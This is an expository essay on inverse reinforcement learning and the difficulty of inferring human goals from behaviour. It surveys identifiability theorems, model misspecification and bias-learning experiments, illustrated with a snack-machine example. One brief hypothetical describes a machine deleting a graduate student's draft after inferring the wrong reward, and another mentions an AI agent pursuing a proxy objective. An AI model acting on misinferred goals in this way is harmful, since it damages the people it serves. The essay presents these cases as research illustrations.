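The best plan under both reward functions is to move to the coast and stay there, even though someone with the rewards in the last column hates moving to the coast and loves coming back inland. For this person, moving brings a reward of −8 in the first year and 2 every year after that, so the plan is worth 10 overall. Waiting a year before moving is worth only 9. Once they are on the coast, staying for good is worth 20, while going inland for a year and then returning is worth 19.

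Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general recipe. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward function to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here γ is the weight on the next period's rewards, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average Φ of the states that the action can lead to. The subtracted term cancels the extra value of the next state, so the value of every action in state s goes up by Φ(s). The differences in value between actions stay the same, so the choices don't change, even for a Boltzmann planner. In the example, Φ is 10 on the coast and 0 inland. Kang also restates a theorem that for a Boltzmann planner, shaping is the only ambiguity, provided we know γ and the effects of each action.

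If we don't know those things either, behaviour leaves much more undetermined. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. By Rawat and Rust's formula, the explanation behind that policy has 11 unknowns: one for γ, two for rewards and eight for the person's beliefs about where each action leads. Those beliefs are probabilities that have to add up to 1, which reduces the total to 7, but the two observed numbers still can't determine them all.

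Economists often deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine was part of the model. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Their disagreement matters only when circumstances change. Setting the reward for any year spent inland to 0 selects the person who likes the coast, and it predicts their moves perfectly. But suppose a new law sends everyone back inland at the end of each year. The wrong anchor would then give a wrong forecast, because someone who likes the coast will go there again every year, while someone with the other reward function will never go, since they would lose 8 each time.

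The new law would also show us which reward function is right. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. How much a single environment reveals depends on the planner, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the remaining ambiguity for all the common planners. If we know only that a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, then according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), their behaviour in general reveals only their favourite action in each state. Boltzmann noise is more informative, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. All these results depend on knowing how the person plans.

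### Three readings of the same evenings

For the person at the snack machine, we don't know that. On the scale of the fitted gap, their choices favour fruit by 2.20 on rested evenings and crisps by 1.73 on tired ones. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| Reading | What the person wants | What else affects the choice | How to stock the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Fruit, by 2.20 every evening | Tiredness pushes them 3.93 towards crisps | Fruit only |
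| Changing taste | Fruit by 2.20 when rested, crisps by 1.73 when tired | Nothing | Both |
| Appearances | Crisps, by 1.73 every evening | When rested, they worry about looking unhealthy, which pushes them 3.93 towards fruit | Crisps, somewhere private |

Under each reading, the want and the push add up to the observed gap, so all three give the same probability to every possible sequence of snacks. Infinitely many other readings do too, because we can choose any number for the steady want, including zero, and set the pushes to make up the difference.

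Observing the person in a new environment may not settle the question here, although it offered a way out in the coast example. Suppose we put a screen around the machine so that nobody sees what the person takes. Under the appearances reading, they should now choose crisps even when rested. But if they do, a defender of the fatigue reading can reply that an audience helps the person stick to what they really want, and that they lapse when alone. This kind of reply wasn't possible in the coast example because we held the planner fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat ambiguity about irrationality as a separate and worse problem, which observing the person in more tasks won't necessarily solve.

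### Knowing everything a person would do

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem". An observer with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. For the snack machine, the table would cover every price, mood, audience and prior conversation. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

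Researchers normally prefer the more accurate of two models, but here the observer can already predict everything the person does, and a perfectly accurate model just copies the person, including their mistakes. To choose better than the person, a machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving to a destination, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

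Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy, π. A planner, p, turns a reward function, R, into a policy, so a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer has to choose among the pairs that fit.

Every reward function R belongs to some fitting pair, because it can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. R could award points for fruit, for crisps or for standing on one leg, and the planner would ignore the points and still return π.

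The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Suppose a machine acts on a person's behalf without knowing their reward function. Under a reward function R, the best policy earns a total of B, the worst earns W, and the machine's policy earns G, so its regret is B − G. Under −R, every total changes sign and the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is G − W. These two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of B − W or more. If we choose the R for which B − W is largest, then B − W is the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. So whatever the machine does, it loses at least half of that maximum under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

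For example, suppose a machine hands the person either fruit or crisps on each of 300 evenings. The snack they want is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. Compared with always giving the snack they want, always giving fruit loses nothing if they want fruit and 600 if they want crisps. Giving each snack half the time loses 300 whichever they want, and no other mixture has a smaller worst-case loss.

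The regret bound came from Everitt and colleagues' earlier study of corrupted reward signals. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little novelty in this part and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity more.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A planner that ignores the person's goals seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure, three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple. For someone who always takes fruit when rested and crisps when tired, they are:

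- **Indifferent:** The person wants nothing, and their planner returns π regardless.
- **Greedy:** Whatever π chooses has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. The planner takes the highest immediate reward, so the person always gets exactly what they want.
- **Anti-greedy:** Whatever π chooses has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0. The planner takes the lowest immediate reward, so the person always picks the snack they dislike.

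The proof that the absurd pairs are simple has two steps. First, we can turn a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy by adding one instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. Second, we can build each absurd pair from the policy with a few more instructions. If each step adds at most 100 bits and the simplest fitting pair takes a million bits, the policy takes at most 1,000,100 and each absurd pair at most 1,000,200.

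A similar argument applies to the reversed reward function. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it flips the sign back and returns p(R), which is π. So if (p, R) is the correct explanation, (−p, −R) also fits, and writing it takes only two extra minus signs. Engineers often switch between these forms, describing the same task as maximising a reward or minimising a loss. We therefore can't tell from the program's length whether its numbers stand for things the person wants or things they want to avoid.

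These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which operations like flipping a sign or finding the largest number take little code. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. One reviewer asked for an upper limit on the extra code, because if it could be long, a huge number of pairs would count as close to the simplest.

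If every extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, a difference of only 10 bits makes the shorter one about 1,000 times as likely. The correct pair could therefore still be the most likely, even if other pairs are almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't be, because a sensible account of a person has to describe their biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify the size of that effect for every product. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to contain that information.

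This part of the argument is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A person's policy is complicated because someone with goals and biases produced it, so the shortest program for the policy might represent those goals and biases and compute the policy from them. The absurd pairs would then contain the correct pair plus some unnecessary code, and a preference for simplicity would reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main evidence against this is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one. The two call this indicative but not a proof. Even if the objection is right, the reversed pair and the correct pair differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter depends on the language.

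Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that also penalises slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude all three absurd pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing one of Armstrong's essays on the result, cautions that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models would fail too.

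### Does the argument undermine science as well?

The same construction seems to work in physics. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions. An absurd alternative with no laws, only a list of everything that ever happens, is at most slightly longer than the shortest theory that produces the same events. Physicists find laws anyway, so the argument may prove too much.

If two physical theories disagree about an untried experiment, someone can run it, and if they agree about every possible experiment, an engineer can use either. By contrast, the complete policy already includes the result of every experiment on the person's behaviour, yet the fatigue and appearances readings would still lead us to recommend different snacks, so we can't ignore the choice between them as the engineer can.

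*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether simplicity is a reliable guide in science, calling the relevance of Occam's razor to science in general obscure and finding no evident relevance to practical decisions. It also discusses the economist Milton Friedman, who advised scientists to choose one hypothesis even when the choice was partly arbitrary, but didn't explain why they should choose only one. The owner of the snack machine could instead keep all three readings in mind and stock both snacks. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help someone who wants fruit and keeps grabbing crisps when tired.

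### People read each other's goals anyway

A more practical objection is that every day, people work out what others want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met the cousin. The inference starts from things we already assume the cousin wants, such as health, so it doesn't require any behaviour involving scorpions. Similarly, someone who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that they hate anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely.

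These examples fit the theorem, because each inference begins with knowledge of the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. We often agree about other people's goals, which is evidence that we share such assumptions. Our agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions are correct, because we usually check our judgement of someone's goals against their later behaviour or other people's judgements.

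Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because speech is a kind of behaviour, and a complete policy already includes everything the person would say. Armstrong (2020) notes in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest explanations of a person is that they are always rational and use words only for effect, like a dishonest politician. If the person at the snack machine says they want fruit, that is an honest report under the fatigue reading, but part of the same effort to look healthy under the appearances reading.

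Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for a machine learning to interpret such evidence. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the machine learns enough from them to interpret everything else people have written on the subject. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too tangled for a few examples to separate. For instance, Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very similar to a taste. In this scenario, the machine would do well on cases like the labelled ones but go wrong elsewhere, and greater intelligence wouldn't help.

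In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to be less impatient when they judge an action than when they take it, so differences between the two may reveal biases. This would require fewer assumptions, though Martin expects that some labelling of biases would still be needed. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a bias that affects approval and action equally.

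Looking inside the brain would provide evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and Bob can win only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She might want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner.

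This would be a real advance, but it requires knowing which part of the algorithm represents the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In the snack machine example, recordings might show that the person's choices on rested evenings depended on who was watching. That would support the appearances reading, but we would still have to decide whether wanting to look healthy is a pressure that distorts the person's choice or simply one of their goals.

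### Assumptions that break the tie

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two assumptions that might make the problem solvable. The first is that people are close to rational. The second is that we know what people want in some tasks and that they plan the same way in others. It is sometimes easy to know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that could safely assume servers want to win the game, and used this to infer what servers believe about the effects of serving in different directions.

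Shah and colleagues simulated people walking around small grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident about the effects of their moves. Each type also had a noisier version. A neural network learned how the people planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then calculated how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible score:

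| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, except that it is the same in every grid | 2.6 |
| Perfectly rational | 67.0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| Starts out rational, then adapts to the data | 86.4 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |

The version without an assumption about rationality or known goals inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started out rational. Its planner and rewards were learned together to reproduce the behaviour, and the rewards were of little use with any other planner. This is a practical example of the problem the theorem describes, and a test of predictions on held-out data would have selected the version with the less useful rewards.

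The two best methods still had a considerable disadvantage because they used neural networks, which plan only approximately. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 for the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. The experiment also used only simulated people, most of whom were close to rational, so it didn't test how well either assumption fits real people.

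In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in the way an algorithm assumes. This could make the algorithm's assumption more accurate, but the algorithm still needs the right assumption about how expressed preferences relate to goals.

At the snack machine, different assumptions lead to different answers, and each can fail:

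| Assumption | Reading it supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly choose what they want | Changing taste | It treats every persistent mistake as a want |
| Wants are stable, and tiredness only impairs choice | Fatigue | Tired people may really want something different |
| People choose most honestly in private | Appearances, if they take crisps behind the screen | An audience may help people do what they really want |
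| People sincerely say what they want | Fatigue, if they always say fruit | They may be saying it to make a good impression |
| People plan here as they do in a task with a known goal | Whichever fits the errors in that task | People may have different biases in different tasks |

These assumptions all take little code, and some are easy to defend in a particular case. If the person complains every morning about last night's crisps, keeps the crisps at home on a high shelf to make them harder to reach, and has asked a colleague to stop them buying any, most of us would accept the fatigue reading. We would be assuming that people who go to such trouble to restrict their own choices usually do want to avoid what they are restricting. This leaves open how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does, and whether people always have a settled goal to find.

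## How much error does a wrong model of the person cause?

No model of a person is exactly right. Small errors in the planner would matter little if they caused only small errors in the inferred reward function, because improving the planner would then bring the inferred rewards closer to the person's real ones. Researchers usually check a model by how well it predicts behaviour, but a model can predict behaviour well even when its reward function is badly wrong.

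### Good predictions from wrong models

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2017), compares the problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. If y is the square of x, the best line has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1, but 5 for x between 2 and 3. More data from the same range only make the estimate more precise, and no single slope is correct for the whole curve. The one-state model of the snack machine has the same defect. It gives a preference for fruit of 0.62 when the person is tired on a third of evenings. In a busy season when they were tired on half of the evenings, it would give 0.10, even if they chose as before both when rested and when tired.

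Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers people's tastes in drinks from what they buy, without data on the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the model may attribute this preference to something that happens to coincide with warm weather, or treat the variation as noise and infer that people hardly care which drink they get. In both cases, it can predict sales well under the conditions in which the data were collected.

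Steinhardt and Evans applied this argument to IRL in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They describe three things that an observer can get wrong about a person:

- **Information.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes they knew this, the best explanation is that they like walking. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting their password may seem to enjoy resetting it.
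- **Actions.** If the observer wrongly believes that a person could have done something, the person seems to have chosen not to. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. A pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about their values, but software that labels the blow as an action has already assumed that it does.
- **Long-term plans.** Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100 per cent, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it the worse predictor.

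More detailed data might favour the right explanation in the last case, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but point out that linguists wrongly expected models with grammatical trees to predict text better than models that ignored grammar. The data may also leave out the important part, as when a website records someone reading course notes every evening but not the exam.

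In another simulation, a person had nine days to finish a tedious task and cared about it, but put it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality gave a very high probability that the person didn't think the task worth the effort. When the person finally did it, the model treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much they cared ended up little higher than before it had any data. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

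As a remedy, Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden variable by whether it predicts well under many different conditions. An inferred liking for walks would fail this test as soon as we told the person that the café was closed. But we seldom have data from those other conditions, which is often why we wanted to infer the reward.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the planner do no harm. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order. A wrong planner is harmless if the person behaves as the assumed planner would with a reward function equivalent to the person's own. Suppose we assume β is 1, but the person is more careful and has a β of 2. They choose like someone with a β of 1 and rewards twice as large, so we infer rewards that are twice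 their true size. Doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank, so the error is harmless.

Now suppose the snack machine displays the crisps at eye level, and this pushes people 0.4 towards crisps without changing what they want. If we don't know about the push, our estimate of how much someone prefers fruit will be 0.4 too low. If someone prefers fruit by 2.20, we infer 1.80 and still rank the snacks correctly. But if they prefer it by 0.20, we infer −0.20 and wrongly conclude that they prefer crisps.

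A less demanding standard requires only that the best policy under the inferred reward function is also the best under the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. This covers a wide range of careless people, but not someone who wants fruit and takes crisps on 85 per cent of the evenings when they are tired.

According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary of this research, the assumption of perfect rationality is highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality is robust to at least moderate error, and the maximum-entropy planner is somewhere in between. But none of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor (the weight on the next period's rewards) or a wrong model of where actions lead. This is worrying because researchers often choose the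 discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

The choice between the coast and inland shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 for each year on the coast and 0 for each year inland. They behave in the same way whether their discount factor is 0.9 or 0.89. If we assume 0.9, reward shaping gives us many other reward functions that fit their behaviour equally well, including this one, which makes being on the coast worth 200 more:

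| Where the year begins | Where the person spends it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | Inland | 0 |
| Inland | Coast | −179 |
| Coast | Coast | 21 |
| Coast | Inland | 200 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on the coast for good is worth 210 and leaving for good is worth 200, so the person should stay. With a discount factor of 0.89, staying is worth only 191, so they should leave. If the person's discount factor is really 0.89, the reward function we inferred would have them live in the wrong place. If we added more than 200, an even smaller error would cause the same reversal.

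In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically. They proved that if the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong at all, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. These are worst cases, and prior knowledge about which rewards are plausible can prevent some of these errors. For example, a method that preferred small rewards would never choose the reward function in the table.

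### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found a worst case, in which a tiny error in the model of the person makes our conclusion as wrong as it could be. In their example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 picks 1, so we infer that they like high numbers. But they might like low numbers and have one bias that makes them overvalue an extremely narrow range around 1. Because the range is so narrow, their planner is almost identical to the one we assumed.

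Hong and colleagues proved that such a bias can be constructed for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, however close the two planners must be. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half its maximum possible value. They consider such cases unlikely in practice because the bias must affect exactly the actions we happened to observe.

Their main result is a limit on the average error under more ordinary conditions:

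average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and those of the assumed planner, given the person's true reward, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. It is zero when the probabilities match. The number c is larger when action probabilities respond more sharply to changes in reward. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

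This result requires that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best, and that a second condition, strong log-concavity, holds. Strong log-concavity means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Most simple biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of only nine squares. In that grid, going up is the best move when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

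We can check the limit using the example of the person who prefers fruit by 0.20 and sees the crisps at eye level. They take fruit on 45 per cent of evenings, and the assumed planner would take it on 55 per cent, so D is about 0.02. If we know the preference is between −1 and 1, c is about 0.16 and the limit is 0.25. The actual squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, which is below the limit.

A limit that shrinks in proportion to D can still be too large to be useful. Hong and colleagues derived an upper bound on D when the discount factor is wrong. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.98, that bound is 500. The practical case for optimism therefore depends more on their experiments.

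In the simplest experiments, a simulated person crossed a grid of 8 by 4 squares towards a goal worth 3. They could also settle for a nearer square worth 1, or get trapped in lava and earn nothing. Their moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too boldly, while others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer square. The algorithm assumed that the person was noisily rational and inferred the goal's value within a range of 1 to 4. In all three layouts, stronger biases produced larger errors in the inferred value. However, the error grew less than proportionally to D, and small values of D never produced large errors.

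*Lunar Lander* gave similar results. The unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game. The researchers used 10,000 observations at a time and repeated each test ten times.

For the human test, the researchers recorded 10 people playing and trained a single network to imitate all of them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this network with a near-perfect player in different proportions to make a series of assumed planners, each closer to the human one than the last. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily along the series, with no sudden large errors. The lack of such errors is the useful finding, because the estimate had to be right at the end, when the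 assumed planner and the human one were the same.

### Why both results can be true

Skalse and Abate's two theorems are consistent with Hong and colleagues' two, despite sounding much more pessimistic, because the two pairs use different measures of error. When the crisps are at eye level, the inferred preference is off by 0.4 for everyone, so the error is always 0.16 by Hong and colleagues' measure. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the error is 0 for the person who prefers fruit by 2.20, and 1, the maximum, for the person who prefers it by 0.20.

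The same difference explains why Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three standard planners is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Someone who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of evenings, and a change of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. The reversal seems harmless if the person barely cares which snack they get, but it would be serious for a very careless person who loves fruit, who could produce the same record.

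The assumptions differ too. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which excludes the reward shaping that caused the trouble on the coast. Each of their experiments also inferred only a single number, which left little room for a completely different explanation. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting reward functions, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and warn that someone who relies on their limit when its conditions don't hold could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

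In practice, it seems reasonable to expect a wrong model of the person to cause little error when we already know most of what they want and only have to fill in a number, such as where they are trying to land. That expectation is much less secure when we have to infer the whole reward function.

### Learning biases from data

If wrong assumptions about people's biases are dangerous, we might try to learn the biases instead. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated how long the work would take. If we wrongly assume that they overvalue immediate rewards, we may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that they can write it again.

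Shah and colleagues tested two algorithms. One is for when we know what a person wants in some tasks, and the other is for when we assume the person is close to rational. Both use a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and its rewards and returns the probability of each move.

The first algorithm trains the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards until the network's moves match the person's. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its estimates of the unknown rewards on 1,000 other maps until the network again reproduces the person's moves.

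The other algorithm works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate perfect planners on simulated maps, then uses the network to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps.

Both algorithms did better on average than the standard assumptions of perfect and Boltzmann rationality, but the results are more informative if we separate the six types of simulated people who always took what they thought was the best move from the six who also made random errors. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward:

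| Planner | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect rationality | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Network, starts out rational and adapts | 87 | 86 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect rationality | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner gave no advantage over the better of the two standard assumptions for people who made no random errors, and only a small one for people who did. Its main benefit was that the researchers didn't have to know which assumption was right. In the table, their conclusion that the imprecision of neural networks outweighs the benefit of learning holds for people who made no random errors. But the exact planner did so badly with people who did make them that both learning algorithms beat it overall.

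In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on many tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The method doesn't need a planner or any other theory of why people behave as they do. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough network, it does as well as any method could with the same behaviour.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the examples showed the arm only reaching towards the destination. A new policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated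 the examples scored 0 or less. On Shah and colleagues' maps, the method equalled or beat the algorithm with known rewards for all 12 types of people.

The method could even learn from an arm that always reached for the wrong place, if its errors were consistent. An observer who assumed rationality would get every goal wrong. The network learns from the known rewards how the errors relate to the goals, which it couldn't learn from behaviour alone.

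What the network learns carries over to a task with unknown rewards only if behaviour there comes from the same distribution as in training. To train it on the snack machine, we would need a group of people whose real wants we knew. If those who took crisps when tired all wanted fruit, the network would learn that taking crisps when tired is a mistake, and would apply this to everyone else, including people who do want crisps when tired. It would also give no warning if people made different kinds of mistakes when choosing a career than when choosing a snack.

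The labels are also a practical difficulty. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the score for a similar pick-and-place test fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover every situation the new policy might reach, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to the wrong situations, and the policy then steered towards them. Schwarzer and colleagues took their labels from a simulator, but a simulator can't supply labels for what humans want.

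### Acting when several rewards remain possible

When several reward functions are possible, another approach is to choose an action that is reasonably good under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods arbitrarily pick one of the possible reward functions and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss and reporting how large that loss could be.

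In one example, a simulated driver likes some roadside objects more than others, and the task is to estimate how much the driver prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39, but after six pieces of evidence, anything from −0.62 to 1.02 is still possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which route the driver prefers. The method can't supply this information, but it shows that more evidence is needed.

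The framework can allow for mistakes by assuming only that the person's behaviour is within a certain distance of the best possible. Suppose the person at the snack machine lost no more than 60 units of reward over 300 evenings. They took crisps on 105 evenings, so if they want fruit, it can be worth at most 0.57 units (60/105) more than crisps. If they want crisps, crisps can be worth at most 0.31 units (60/195) more than fruit. Over another 300 evenings, always giving them fruit could lose 92 units, and always giving them crisps could lose 171. The safest policy is to give them fruit 65 per cent of the time, which loses at most 60.

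The cautious machine therefore takes fruit exactly as often as the person already does. It copies them, mistakes included, because we have assumed only a limit on how bad their own behaviour can be. Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation methods can be seen as versions of their approach. To do better than the person, the machine needs a stronger assumption, and its guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

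### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

We may not need to know someone's exact reward function just to predict what they will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an AI agent's behaviour in one setting reveals about its behaviour in another. They assumed that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, that its beliefs about its original setting are accurate, and that we know its goal.

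One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient that level of blood pressure, and it must choose between the treatments again.

A is the obvious answer, but we can't predict whether the AI will choose it, because the AI has never seen what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60 per cent. It might predict that either drug would then work for all of them or for none. Overall, it could expect A to work for between 40 and 100 per cent of patients and B for between 20 and 80 per cent, so its preference for A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 70 per cent of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with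 the same results, A would work for at least 70 per cent and B for at most 65 per cent, so the AI would have to choose A.

The more common the new conditions were in the old setting, the more we can predict. Observing the agent in several settings also helps. If we know that something about the patients will change, but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.

People meet these assumptions less well than an ideal agent does, and Bellot and colleagues examine the effect of relaxing them. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting can be off by up to 0.1, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the agent notices only large differences between options, we can rule out an option only when another is better by more than the smallest difference the agent notices.

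They also consider an agent that pursues a proxy, such as its own idea of a healthy patient, instead of the outcome we measure. If at least 90 per cent of the patients we count as healthy are also healthy by the proxy, the agent's preference for A is between −0.64 and 0.82. If we don't know how the proxy relates to the outcome we measure, the range is −1 to 1, the same as if we had never observed the agent.

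## What if the objective behind the behaviour is not what the person wants?

Someone who wants fruit but presses the button for crisps has failed at their operative objective, the one they are trying to achieve. Someone who wants crisps, presses the right button and enjoys them has achieved theirs, but it may differ from their endorsed objective, the one they would hold if they knew more about their health or thought about it calmly.

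A better model of the planner helps only with mistakes in pursuing an objective, such as pressing the wrong button. By accounting for more of these mistakes, it brings the inferred reward function closer to whatever drives the person's choices. But even if we inferred this perfectly, we wouldn't know whether the person would stand by it. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. An observer could understand this person's beliefs, plans and enjoyment exactly and still not know whether a machine should help them smoke or serve the wishes they would have if they knew the risks.

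If we already knew what a person endorses, we could make that the objective in the model and count everything that separates them from it as part of the planner. Smoking would then be a planning error. But we can't find this division from behaviour alone, because many other ways of dividing planner from objective fit the same behaviour equally well, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

### The inversion problem

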